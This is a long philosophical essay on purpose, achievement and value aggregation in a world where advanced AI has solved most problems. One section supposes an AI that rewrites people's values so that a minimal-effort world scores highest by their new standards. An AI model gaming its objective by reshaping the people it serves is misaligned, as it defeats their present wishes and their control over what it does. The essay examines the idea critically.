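On this definition, climbing Everest is a game if the climber aims to stand on the summit and turns down an easier way of getting there. If Mira could take a helicopter, her climb would be unnecessary, but the slope would be just as steep. Offering her a teleporter as well wouldn't change anything further. A solved world can't make her climb redundant, because she never needed to make it.

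Suits thought work would turn into games in the same way. One of his characters, Striver, wants to build houses in a world where anyone can get a house by asking. Another, Seeker, wants to do science although computers already hold all the answers. Since neither needs the result, both choose an inefficient way to get it for the sake of the activity, as a golfer does.

Suits's claim that games would be the only thing left to do seems too strong. Two friends who talk all evening aren't trying to overcome an obstacle, and neither is someone watching the sea. Suits also raises a serious problem for his own view. At the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision of people who decide that a life of nothing but games isn't worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that scientists should solve the old problems again, and eventually they outlaw the computers.

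Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) gives a reason to think they would be making a mistake. On her account, an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes a product. A process is difficult if it takes a lot of effort, and a person is competent if she understands what she is doing well enough that her success isn't luck. By this definition, Mira achieves something by climbing the mountain but not by flying. The value of an achievement comes largely from exercising will and reason, so even a useless product can result from a real achievement.

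If Bradford is right, most achievement doesn't depend on need, and the argument's first premise applies to fewer achievements than it seemed to. Technology could still threaten achievement by making everything easy. If a surgeon gave Mira muscles that let her climb Everest in half an hour without effort, the climb would no longer be an achievement, even though she did it herself. She would have to refuse the muscles or find a climb that was difficult even with them.

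In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher builds on Suits to defend a utopia of games. He argues that people can develop skill, practise a craft and form friendships in games, and that these can be valuable even when the outcome of the game is trivial. He compares this with a "cyborg utopia", in which people upgrade their bodies and brains to keep pace with machines. The upgrades might let people keep contributing something needed, but Danaher worries that they would prolong the competition and pressure of working life. He therefore accepts that people would lose most of their influence over the outside world, and argues that they could flourish without it.

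This is a reasonable defence of games, but we can't test it well today because people who love games usually play them alongside jobs, families and other obligations. Retired people come closer to Danaher's case, though most worked for decades first and many still help care for someone.

### A disease an AI could cure

Some goals are harder to turn into games. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a year. An AI could cure it today, and Mira could find the cure by herself in twenty years. Leaving the problem for Mira would mean 20,000 more deaths, and no account of achievement makes that acceptable.

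Yudkowsky, who wants the future to contain what he calls high challenge, agrees about such cases. He imagines someone who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, learning new skills and making friends. An alien superintelligence then offers her the cure for thirty dollars. He thinks she should take it, because the patients matter more than her project. But he also thinks a goal like this can't be the long-run meaning of life, since it ends once somebody reaches it. For lasting meaning, people need activities that are good to pursue as well as good to complete.

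He doesn't think easy entertainment would be enough. A computer game is a kind of artificial work, and players buy it for the difficulty. A game that only announced they had won wouldn't satisfy them. So he would have machines remove low-quality work to make room for better work, and he wants the challenges to be real. In a race, for example, the other runners should be conscious beings rather than imitations, and Mira should rely on her own skill and have a real chance of losing.

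After the AI has cured the disease, Mira could seal the cure away and spend twenty years rediscovering it. If she succeeded, she would satisfy Bradford's definition of achievement just as well as if nobody had known the cure. But her work would no longer serve its purpose, because it wouldn't save anyone.

Even today, a discovery often makes less difference than its fame suggests. Suppose Mira finds a cure that saves about 1,000 people a year. If a rival would have found it a year later, she saves about 1,000 people. If an AI would have found it an hour later, she saves about a tenth of a person on average, though the work is just as hard. Scientists are proud of discoveries that others were about to make, as Darwin could be of natural selection even though Alfred Russel Wallace had reached the same idea. So people's pride doesn't closely follow the difference they make. It may depend more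 on being among the first to understand something, which would also be impossible if machines had already discovered everything.

### Being needed by someone in particular

Bostrom challenges the second premise most directly by arguing that people can want things that only a particular person can supply. Alexander describes an extreme version in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber now has a purpose, which is to save the other person from sadness. The person who makes the pledge benefits too, because she has made a difference by giving the climber that purpose.

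Suppose Ada's happiness is 10 whatever Tomas does. She has her brain altered so that her happiness will stay at 10 if he reaches the summit and fall to 4 if he fails. If his chance of success is 70%, her expected happiness is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Tomas can now make a difference of 6 points to her happiness, but she loses 1.8 points on average, and even his success only keeps her at 10. The scheme improves things overall only if having this purpose is worth more than 1.8 points to him. If his success were certain, she would lose nothing, but the climb would no longer be a challenge.

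Alexander finds the idea gimmicky, and in Clearer Thinking Bostrom admits the two-person version is a bit hokey. The problem is that Ada adopted the preference only to make Tomas useful, so if he cares about her, the easiest way for him to help is to persuade her to have her brain changed back.

The subtler versions are more convincing. Spencer Greenberg, who interviews Bostrom, gives the example of a wedding speech. If Ada asks Tomas to speak at her wedding and he reads out an AI's speech without putting any thought into it, he has let her down, even if the speech is better than anything he could have written. She didn't ask him just to keep him busy, and she has no reason to stop wanting a speech he has thought about. Traditions can work the same way. If the members of a community built robots to perform its rituals, most would say the tradition had ended.

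So the second premise is false as it stands, because the AI can't be Tomas. But this restores only one kind of usefulness. Ada needs him because they have been friends for years, and a surgeon whose patients prefer a machine has no similar tie to them. The reply also depends on people continuing to want one another. Greenberg mentions a friend who would still choose him over an AI to discuss her problems, but would no longer choose some of her other friends over one. Bostrom thinks later generations may regard a preference for human company as a hang-up. If Ada came to feel that way, Tomas would lose this purpose too, even though he could still write a speech.

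### Whether sport and religion would last

Alexander doubts that sport and religion, two of Bostrom's main refuges, would survive the knowledge available in a solved world. In weightlifting, his example, success depends on a lifter's biology and training, and the sport is exciting because nobody fully understands either. If a computer could read a person's genes, prescribe the perfect training and predict exactly how much she would lift in a year, only a few people with the best genes would compete. They would compete to follow the programme most exactly, and one would lose because he missed a session to go to his mother's funeral.

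Team games would be harder to predict, since a gust of wind can move a ball, but technology could make them unfair. If people had robot bodies, the richest player could buy the best one, and if parents could select their children's genes, anyone whose parents hadn't would have no chance. Officials would have to decide which advantages were unfair, and Alexander thinks that most sporting talent would then consist of finding loopholes in their definitions.

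His first objection is stronger for spectators than for athletes. A weightlifter whose success was correctly forecast still has to raise the same weight, and on Bradford's account still achieves something by doing so. Yudkowsky's condition that a racer must have a real chance of losing can also be met, because he means only that nobody should have fixed the result in advance, and he doesn't mind if the laws of physics determine it. The forecast does remove suspense, though people could agree not to look at it. Machines performing better than people wouldn't be enough to stop people from competing or watching. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, and people still play chess and watch each other's games.

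The objection about bodies is harder to answer. A sport could require identical bodies, as some sailing races require identical boats, so that skill would decide the result. But if engineers could also redesign minds, the same dispute would arise about skill, and making minds identical would turn the contest into something like a lottery. To keep sport going, people would have to agree on some differences that nobody may alter, which they could probably do only if they cared more about the sport than about winning.

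Religion appeals to Bostrom because a robot can't fast or repent for someone. In EconTalk's *Purpose, Pleasure, and Meaning in a World Without Work*, he discusses why religion might become even more necessary. Alexander replies that minds far more intelligent than ours might find out which religion, if any, is true. Worship would lose its point if none is. If one is true, believers would know exactly what each act of worship achieved, and going to church might feel like an administrative chore. He also asks how people could pray without unmet needs, or repent if they could edit away their sinful desires.

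This assumes that religion depends on uncertainty and need, but only some religious practice does. Prayers of thanks don't require an unmet need. Thomas Aquinas held that faith ends in heaven, where the blessed see God directly, while love remains. Someone who accepts this view has no reason to expect certainty to make worship dull. Atheists could keep some rituals as well. In Alexander's own example, a hard-working grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, and no discovery about God would change what she wanted.

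He is more enthusiastic about setting aside zones where no AI will help, an idea Bostrom mentions only in passing. A climber who fell into a crevasse there could die, and a weightlifter could train without knowing her limits.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians already face the prospect that AI will make them redundant. In July 2026, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicted that within a few years AI would surpass humans at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and finding insightful definitions. In September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and on 6 October it released hundreds of manuscripts claiming advances across mathematics. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin described his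 own field as "annihilated", and that many young researchers now wonder whether a career in mathematics makes sense.

Klainerman, who has spent years proving that black holes are stable, is hopeful. He thinks the pessimists confuse mathematics with proving theorems. The nineteenth-century mathematician Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then used the symmetries of an equation's solutions to explain why. His ideas transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof. Klainerman's proof about black holes is well over 2,000 pages long, and he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter one that reveals the essential ideas. If an AI gave him a complete proof of something interesting, he would try to understand it and then look for new questions.

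Klainerman makes the same reply to his colleague Gregory Conti, who fears that AI will take away people's reasons to strive. He says Conti assumes that machines will use up everything worth doing, whereas solving one problem often reveals others. He also thinks that people with less compulsory work could have more time for family, friendship, art and public service.

His optimism rests mainly on rejecting the second premise. He argues that AI learns from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that produced them, and that nobody has explained how it could invent concepts as Galois did. But Tsimerman's prediction covers definitions and conjectures as well as proofs. If Tsimerman is right, a machine could also be the first to ask and answer the new questions that Klainerman looks forward to.

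Mathematicians could still want to understand the answers. Even when an AI understands Galois's theory, Mira for now has to study to understand it herself. This purpose would survive even if Tsimerman were right, until technology of the kind Bostrom imagines could put the theory straight into her head. She would then no longer need to study to understand it, just as a climber with a helicopter waiting doesn't need to climb Everest to reach the top.

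The mathematicians' distress is mixed evidence about purpose, because they also have ordinary professional worries. Klainerman says that researchers may stop sharing unfinished ideas if someone with an AI can finish them first and take the credit. Duminil-Copin compares the releases to strip mining, which Klainerman takes to mean that companies extract results without sustaining the community that produced the ideas. A guaranteed salary and fair rules about credit would ease some of these worries. These measures would help doctoral students less, because they usually learn research by extending other people's work. An AI can now do much of that work, so a student may get results without gaining the understanding and independence it was meant to teach.

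## Whether a value is lost if nobody misses it

The mathematicians who fear redundancy still want to do mathematics. But technology that could put a theory straight into someone's head could probably also remove the wish to work it out. If an AI removed that wish from everybody, or raised children who never had it, nobody would feel useless or complain.

The forum post *Utopic Nightmares* defends a change of this kind. It argues that boredom was useful while people had discoveries to make, but that a society with nothing left to improve could edit it out of the human mind. It adds that people already manage their emotions, for example by avoiding people who make them hateful, and that if life without boredom were less exciting, the same technology could restore the excitement. One reader replied that it would be morally repugnant to alter their own mind to stop caring about learning. When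 the author asked whether they would accept the thrill of discovery without any discoveries, supposing there were none left to make, the reader said they would rather die.

The two disagree about whose desires should count. They can't settle this by naming more things people would lose, because the author can always propose removing the desire for those things too.

A person can lose something without missing it. Suppose Tomas's aunt leaves him a painting and a dishonest lawyer keeps it. Tomas never misses the painting, but he has lost it, and he would object if he found out. The treatment is a harder case because treated people wouldn't object even if they knew everything that had happened to them.

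### Present values, future values and both

Suppose an AI can build Effort or Ease and can also change what people want. It could even make them content with a bare field, just as the genie rewired people to lie on the ground. The scores below are invented.

| Future | Score by present values | Score by the values of the people in it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, with people as they are | 8 | 8 |
| Ease, with people as they are | 6 | 6 |
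| Ease, with people who no longer want struggle | 4 | 10 |
| A bare field, with people who want only to lie in it | 0 | 10 |

Effort scores highest by present values. The last two tie for the highest score when each future is judged by the values of the people in it, although one is a rich civilisation and the other is a field. Every world gets the highest score from some possible value function. If the AI can install any function, it can get the highest score with any world, so this standard no longer gives it a reason to prefer one world to another. The AI could succeed completely by choosing the world that takes the least work and rewriting the people to suit it.

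Judging by present values prevents this but has its own problem. If Americans in 1800 had fixed their values permanently, their descendants could never have accepted interracial marriage. People also change enormously as they grow up, and Bostrom and Ord point out in *The Reversal Test* (2006) that we don't think this is bad for children. A rule that always deferred to the earlier self would let a six-year-old reject the changes that come with growing up. It also isn't obvious why people alive today should have an authority over their descendants that they wouldn't grant to their ancestors.

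An AI that guided the world would influence schools, work and entertainment, and so affect what people wanted, whether or not it meant to. This is a problem for a rule that counts later values unless the AI caused the change.

Under a third standard, a change is acceptable only if people endorse it both before and after. If Mira is depressed, a treatment that restores her interest in painting could meet this standard, since she may want it now and be glad of it later. Removing her desire for novelty fails, because she would be glad afterwards but objects now. The standard rules out the bare field, but it leaves many comparisons open, since people's values before and after a change may conflict on everything else.

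Most of the protection comes from the earlier endorsement. An AI that can rewrite Mira can make her grateful for it, so her gratitude is weak evidence that the change was good for her. Her consent beforehand is stronger evidence, provided the AI didn't manipulate her into giving it. She has to consent at the start to the final result, as well as to each step. Otherwise the AI could reduce her desire for novelty by a tenth, wait for her to get comfortable, and ask again, until she reached a state that would have horrified her at the start.

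The standard would have blocked some good changes, including some of those since 1800. One could ask instead what the earlier people would endorse after learning more and thinking longer, as in CEV, but the result might then depend on the method of reflection. The standard also gives little guidance about children whom an AI raises without a desire for struggle, because they have no earlier selves to consult and the treatment takes nothing away from them. Any objection that their lives lack something valuable has to rest on other people's values, or on a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's values.

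### Nozick's experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that a life can lack something good without the person noticing. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. They would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. In a later version, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, friendly aliens provide machines for everybody, so nobody has to stay behind to help others, and users forget having plugged in. Nozick expected most people to refuse. The argument runs:

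1. If only the feel of a life matters to how good it is for the person living it, people should plug in for their own sake.
2. Most people judge that they shouldn't.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
4. So the feel of a life is not all that matters.

People tend to refuse Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused had misunderstood the choice and rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Philosophers seem no better at imagining the scenario as described. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guido Löhr found failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39%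 of the laypeople.

Felipe De Brigard tested another explanation by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine and could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose to leave when told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If contact with reality mattered a great deal, a life that was both real and luxurious should have attracted more than half. De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. He still defends this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), and adds that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

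His experiment is weaker than these percentages suggest. Each scenario had only about 24 participants, so the difference between 54% and 50% is about one person. He also never gave the same students Nozick's original choice. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that the reversed story is still biased towards the familiar, because the machine is now familiar and people will favour staying in it. If so, it is notable that half the students would leave everything they had known for a reality they knew nothing about.

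Weijers tried to write a scenario in which neither option was the familiar one. His participants advised a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine without knowing it and had most of his best experiences there. Of 82 participants, about 55% said that Boris should choose the machine, compared with the 16% who chose it in Nozick's scenario. In intermediate versions of the story, reducing distractions added 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and giving Boris a past in both worlds added another 12, according to *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019). Attachment to the status quo therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of the refusal to choose the machine.

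Boris's machine also offered far more pleasure than his real life. As Rowland points out, someone can value reality and still give it up for enough pleasure. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that both lives were equally happy, and 73 of 81 participants chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it a serious mistake not to have let participants answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said in their explanation that it made no difference, and that indifferent people should have split about evenly between the two answers. That seems fair, but the result doesn't show how much reality matters, because anyone who thinks it might matter even a little would choose it when both lives are equally happy.

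People may value reality partly for the other people in it. The philosopher Basil Smith argued that people who refuse to switch worlds may rationally want to keep particular people and places, and needn't be biased. Weijers later offered a machine to 140 Americans, and 42% accepted. When he told another 101 that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, 68% accepted. They would have lost touch with these people either way, but reality was much less attractive without them.

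Nozick's experience machine supports the claim that people can lose something without missing it. It doesn't show that people lose anything when the AI removes one of their values, because the machine changes what people experience and not what they value. If Mira wants to write a novel and the machine only makes her believe she is writing one, she fails by her own standard. If the AI removes her wish to write, she no longer has that standard, so her life can't fail to meet it.

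Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that would make people feel much better without changing their perception of the world. Acceptance rose from 29% to 53%, so many people who object to living in an illusion apparently don't object to altering their feelings. This variation is a little closer to removing a value, but the pill doesn't remove any desires either.

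### How much of a good thing people want

Present values may also be less demanding than a designer would expect. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked people what levels of various good things they would choose if they could have any level. The first study surveyed 2,392 people in nine regions, and the second covered 27 countries. The paper's abstract gives the second study's sample as 6,239, but the method section reports 5,650 people left after checks on residence and attention.

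Participants rated their ideal health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem from 0 to 100, and most of the averages fell between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third chose the maximum for health, but fewer than one in ten did for happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123, after the researchers reduced a few enormous answers to 228. The median person wanted to live to 90 with normal ageing, or to 120 with a pill for eternal youth. Even with the pill, only 29% wanted to live for ever.

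The researchers expected more modest ideals in cultures influenced by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. They argue that these cultures, which they call "holistic", encourage people to see good and bad as connected, expect change, and regard themselves as part of a larger whole. On the combined scale, people in holistic cultures averaged 74 and others 80 in the first study, and 72 and 78 in the second. In both studies, the median ideal lifespan, assuming eternal youth, was 100 years in holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere. The gap in ideal IQ was about eight points in the first study but only three in the second.

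People wrote in their own numbers for IQ and lifespan, so a habit of avoiding the ends of rating scales can't easily explain all this. Indonesia and the Philippines, which are Asian but not holistic by this definition, also had some of the highest ideals. But the researchers classified countries without measuring how individuals thought, and the groups overlap. In the second study, for example, China averaged 79 and Germany 72.

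Hornsey and colleagues found no reliable overall gap between the two groups in their ideals about society, such as morality, equality of opportunity and freedom from crime, though in the second study people in non-holistic cultures wanted more freedom and creativity. National averages in that study ranged from 61 in South Korea to 82 in the Philippines, so the lack of an overall gap isn't evidence that everybody wants the same society. The researchers also suggest that people may find it harder to imagine an ideal society than an ideal life, which would make their answers less consistent and hide a real difference.

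These answers are a problem for a value function that always rises as people get more happiness, freedom or years of life. An AI with such a function would push everybody's happiness to 100, although most people say they would stop earlier. But people can choose 80 even if happiness is always good, because 100 on the survey's scale meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". Suppose Mira's life gains one point for each unit of happiness, *h*, but above 60 she also loses some sadness that she thinks fitting, such as grief for a friend. If that loss subtracts (*h* − 60)²/40 points, her total is 70 at *h* = 80 but only 60 at *h* = 100. Her value function is consistent and peaks at 80, even though more happiness is always good in itself.

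The survey results also fit other explanations. Someone might choose less than complete freedom because she expects other people to abuse theirs, or choose a lifespan of 90 because she knows people who lived to 90. A reader of *Utopic Nightmares* had heard that when people are asked how much income would be enough, they usually name about ten times their own, whatever it is. Hornsey and colleagues also asked about ideal income, but discarded the answers because some people seemed to have given weekly or monthly figures. If ideals shift with circumstances, a stated peak may partly reflect what a person is used to.

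### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

People might have good reason to keep what they are used to. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued for this in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), although he was a socialist and didn't think that anyone had reason to preserve injustice. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A valuable thing, such as an old building or a friendship, matters as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value it contains.
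2. Anyone who values a thing in this way has a reason to want it to go on existing.
3. So there is some reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if its replacement would be somewhat better.

Cohen had an eraser that he had used for decades, and he didn't want to exchange it even for an identical one. It mattered only to him, because of his history with it, but he thought it was right to feel similarly about things that are valuable in themselves. Few parents would swap their child for a slightly kinder one. Someone who would replace anything as soon as a better version appeared seems to value only the qualities of things, not the things themselves.

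Suppose a town has a library worth 10, and an AI can replace it with one worth 11. An AI that maximises value will demolish the old library, then demolish the new one when it can build one worth 12. If Cohen's view gives whatever already exists a bonus of 2, the old library counts as 12 and stays. If the town had built the library worth 11 first, it would count as 13 and stay. A value function can represent this pattern by scoring the town's whole history, but not by scoring only its final state. Even with the bonus, the AI would replace the old library with one worth 20. Cohen didn't claim that the reason to conserve always prevails, and he gave no exact rule for when it does.

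Applied to people, his view gives an AI a reason not to replace humanity with happier beings, or Mira's character with a more contented one, even if the replacements would score higher. The view doesn't require anyone to show that the human desire for struggle is ideal.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord suspect that people who resist such changes often suffer from status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. There is plenty of evidence for this bias. In one study, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60% preferred the service they already had, and 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58% preferred their own service and 6% wanted the more reliable one.

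The reversal test can detect this bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse, we ask whether decreasing it would make things better. If they reject both changes, they are claiming that the present level is better than those on either side. Few possible levels can have this property, so the person needs to explain why we happen to be at one of them.

Suppose Tomas opposes raising the healthy human lifespan from 80 years to 100 because people with more time would waste it. By that reasoning, people should use their time even better if they lived only to 60. If he rejects 60 too, he has to say what is special about 80. A US presidential council on bioethics faced the same problem when it worried that longer lives might be worth less. It said that it didn't consider the present lifespan ideal, but that it wouldn't want a shorter one either.

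Tomas could defend his view by saying that evolution has already produced the best lifespan, but evolution selects for reproduction, not good lives, and it did so in very different conditions. He could point to the trouble of changing pensions and careers, though people would go through that only once and would enjoy the extra years permanently. Or he could appeal to risk, but then he should also count the chance that longer lives would bring unexpected benefits.

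To test all these defences together, Bostrom and Ord propose a "double reversal". Suppose pollution is about to shorten healthy life by 20 years, and a permanent treatment that slows ageing would exactly make up for it. Tomas would presumably want people to take the treatment. Years later the pollution clears, and people can expect to live to 100. To get back to 80, they would have to pollute the air again or take up smoking. If Tomas thinks this is absurd, he should also think the treatment would be good today, when there is no pollution, because it has the same result.

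This argument is strong for lifespan but weaker for the desire for novelty. Suppose a chemical is about to dull everyone's curiosity, and a permanent treatment offsets it. When the chemical disappears, people will be more curious than they are now, and hardly anyone would want to dull them again. By the double reversal test, making people more curious would be good. Now suppose the chemical makes everyone restless and the treatment calms them. When it disappears, people will be calmer and less eager for novelty than they are now, and many of us would leave them that way. By the same test, reducing the desire for novelty also seems good. Someone who gives both answers may simply be reluctant to interfere, in which case the test has shown only another attachment to the way things are going.

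Bostrom and Ord also admit that the test is less decisive for large changes, because a large interval is more likely than a small one to contain the best level. A person could accept slightly less boredom and still reject a life with no desire for novelty. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook a way for defenders of the status quo to give the explanation it requires.

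Cohen's view withstands the test when it concerns particular things. He never claimed that the old library was the best possible one, so he doesn't have to explain how we happened to end up with the best. He would also expect people to want to keep the old library before a change and the new one after it, since each exists at the time. Calling this preference a bias assumes that it is inappropriate, which Cohen denies. The test's objection still applies when people defend an amount, such as 80 years of life or the present quantity of struggle. Cohen's argument therefore gives Tomas a reason to preserve his friends, but not to let them die at 80.

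His argument also applies only to people as they are at the time. If an AI had already removed everyone's desire for struggle, the resulting calm people would be existing valuable things too, and the same reasoning would count against changing them back. The argument gives more reason to spare Mira the treatment than to spare children who don't exist yet, unless human curiosity counts as a tradition that each generation has reason to continue.

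Another objection is that designing children's desires gives one generation too much control over the next. Bostrom and Ord also apply the reversal test here. Parents already influence their children through their choice of partner, their diet in pregnancy and how they raise them, so anyone who thinks more control would be bad should say whether less would be better. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, seems to think less would be better. His objection may therefore pass the test, but it applies to ambitious parents today as well as to an AI.

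## Aggregation rules that protect minority values

If an AI may not make people agree by changing what they want, it has to build a world for people who still disagree. Suppose Mira and Ada want all the world's resources to go to Ease, and Tomas wants them all to go to Effort. The AI can give a share *s* to Ease and the remaining 1 − *s* to Effort. Each person's score is the share their ideal receives, so Mira and Ada each score *s* and Tomas scores 1 − *s*. The share Effort gets depends on the rule that combines these scores.

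### Three rules for one division

Adding the scores gives *s* + *s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 + *s*. The total rises with *s*, so the best division is *s* = 1, and Effort disappears. Tomas always loses one point for every two that Mira and Ada gain together, however little he has left.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a different bargaining rule in 1950. It chooses the division that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over a fallback, which is what they would get if they failed to agree. If the fallback is 0 for all three, the product is *s* × *s* × (1 − *s*) = *s*² − *s*³. This is largest at *s* = 2/3, where its slope, 2*s* − 3*s*², is zero, so Ease gets two thirds of the resources and Effort one third. Here the rule divides resources in proportion to the number of supporters, and it never leaves anyone with nothing, because a single zero would make the product zero.

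Maximin makes the lowest score as high as possible. The lower of *s* and 1 − *s* is highest when they are equal, so each ideal gets half. If a million people wanted Ease and only Tomas wanted Effort, Effort would still get half, which may be more protection than one person can reasonably ask for.

| Rule | Share for Ease | Scores of Mira, Ada and Tomas | Share for Ease if Tomas's scores triple |
|---|---|---|---|
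| Sum | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Nash product | 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Maximin | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4 |

The last column shows which rules need interpersonal comparisons. If Tomas's scores triple, the sum becomes 3 − *s*, which is highest when he gets everything. Under maximin he gets less than before, because a quarter of the resources now lifts him to the same level as the others. The Nash product triples at every value of *s*, so its highest point stays where it was, and the unit of Tomas's scale doesn't affect the result.

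But the Nash rule needs a fallback. Suppose that without an agreement Tomas could keep half the resources for Effort and the other half would be wasted. The product is then *s*² × (1/2 − *s*), which is highest at *s* = 1/3. Tomas gets two thirds because he would still have half without an agreement, while Mira and Ada would have nothing. The number of parties also matters. If Mira and Ada bargained as a single party, the product in the original example would be *s*(1 − *s*), and each ideal would get half.

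Maximizing the total score is less harsh on Tomas when the first resources an ideal receives matter most. If everyone's score were the square root of their ideal's share, the total would be highest at *s* = 0.8, and Effort would keep a fifth of the resources. Under the original scoring, Tomas loses everything only because each extra unit of resources is worth as much to Mira and Ada as the one before.

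### Values that nobody can divide

Suppose instead that Tomas wants nobody to suffer anywhere, while Mira and Ada want a world in which people can still get hurt. Giving Tomas a third of the planets wouldn't give him a third of what he wants, since people would go on suffering on the others. The same problem arises with a wish to abolish death everywhere.

Suppose Tomas scores 1 when nobody suffers and 0 otherwise. If the AI allows suffering, Mira, Ada and Tomas score 1, 1 and 0. If it prevents suffering, they score 0, 0 and 1. The sum is higher when the AI allows suffering. The Nash product and the lowest score are zero either way, so the two options tie under both of those rules.

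The AI could instead hold a lottery. If it allows suffering with probability *p*, the expected scores are *p*, *p* and 1 − *p*, so the earlier calculations apply. Maximizing the Nash product gives *p* = 2/3, and maximin gives *p* = 1/2. The lottery treats everyone fairly before the draw, but afterwards one side gets its whole ideal and the other gets nothing.

Many people hold such values less absolutely. If Tomas cares about how many people suffer, every planet without suffering is worth something to him, so dividing the planets helps. He might also accept a world in which people face only risks they have chosen. Such a compromise requires changing the options, which none of the three formulas does.

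### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord designed a procedure for such compromises, though they meant it for one person who doesn't know which moral theory is true. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) describes an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. A parliament could represent a population if each ideal had delegates in proportion to its number of supporters. Dale and Saad argue for a parliamentary approach to AI in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*.

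Under ordinary majority voting, 60 delegates could ignore the other 40. To prevent this, Bostrom proposes having the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, even though the option with the most votes always wins.

Suppose the parliament has to settle two issues. Winning the first is worth 1 to the majority and 10 to the minority, and winning the second is worth 10 to the majority and 1 to the minority. Under majority voting, the majority wins both and scores 11, and the minority scores 0. If the delegates believe in the lottery, the majority expects 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 and the minority expects 0.4 × 11 = 4.4. Both sides would do better if each won the issue it cares about most and scored 10, so all the delegates vote for that deal.

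Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives 40% of her credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to a view that also counts vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against eating pork. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. The pie is best under her most probable theory, while the linguine is most likely to be permissible, at 50%. But most delegates in the parliament strongly object to the pie and some strongly object to the clams, while none strongly object to the curry. Newberry and Ord therefore expect the parliament to settle on the curry, even though it is permissible under views with only 30% of Kira's credence.

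The parliament doesn't compare how much is at stake for different theories, so a theory can't gain influence by treating everything as enormously important. On one such theory, killing an insect is as bad as killing a person. If Kira added up scores weighted by probability, that theory could determine how she lived even if she thought it very unlikely, but in the parliament it would have only a few delegates. This protection depends on the voting rule. Newberry and Ord point out that if delegates honestly scored every option and the highest total won, the parliament would be equivalent to a weighted sum.

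They also think a parliament is better at finding compromises. Suppose one theory scores options A, B and C at 10, 1 and 5, and another scores them at 1, 10 and 5. C never has the highest weighted total, however the theories are weighted, but delegates might agree on it because neither theory rates it as terrible. But a coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 5.5 under both theories, so delegates who cared only about expected scores would prefer the toss. C is the better choice only if avoiding a result that either theory rates as terrible is especially important.

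A parliament can also be inconsistent, because its delegates can form a majority cycle as Mira, Tomas and Ada did. If it decides issues one at a time, it can miss deals like the one worth 10 to each side. Deciding everything at once would avoid both problems, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide about a whole life, let alone about the future of humanity.

Real people would notice that the lottery never took place, and the majority would then have no reason to make concessions. A real lottery would keep that incentive but occasionally choose something that almost everybody rejects.

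*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) uses bargaining theory to make the parliamentary metaphor more precise. If the delegates use the Nash rule and have only two options, the result can't reflect which theory has more at stake. Rescaling a theory's scores doesn't change the result, and each theory's favourite can always be rescaled to 1 and the other option to 0. When the delegates bargain over several issues, the result can still reflect that one issue matters more than another under a given theory.

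### Trade and threats

People with different ideals may do much better than they would by dividing resources in proportion to their numbers. Forethought imagines that most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group wants as much total happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the small group takes all the other reachable galaxies, both get almost everything they want. Groups could also trade if they prefer different kinds of planets, want resources at different times, or accept different levels of risk.

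Sometimes the same resources can serve two ideals. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, dividing the resources equally might give each group a score of 0.5. Creating beings who are both blissful and wise might give each group 0.9. Forethought expects advanced AI to make such deals easier by searching for them and enforcing contracts between people who don't trust each other.

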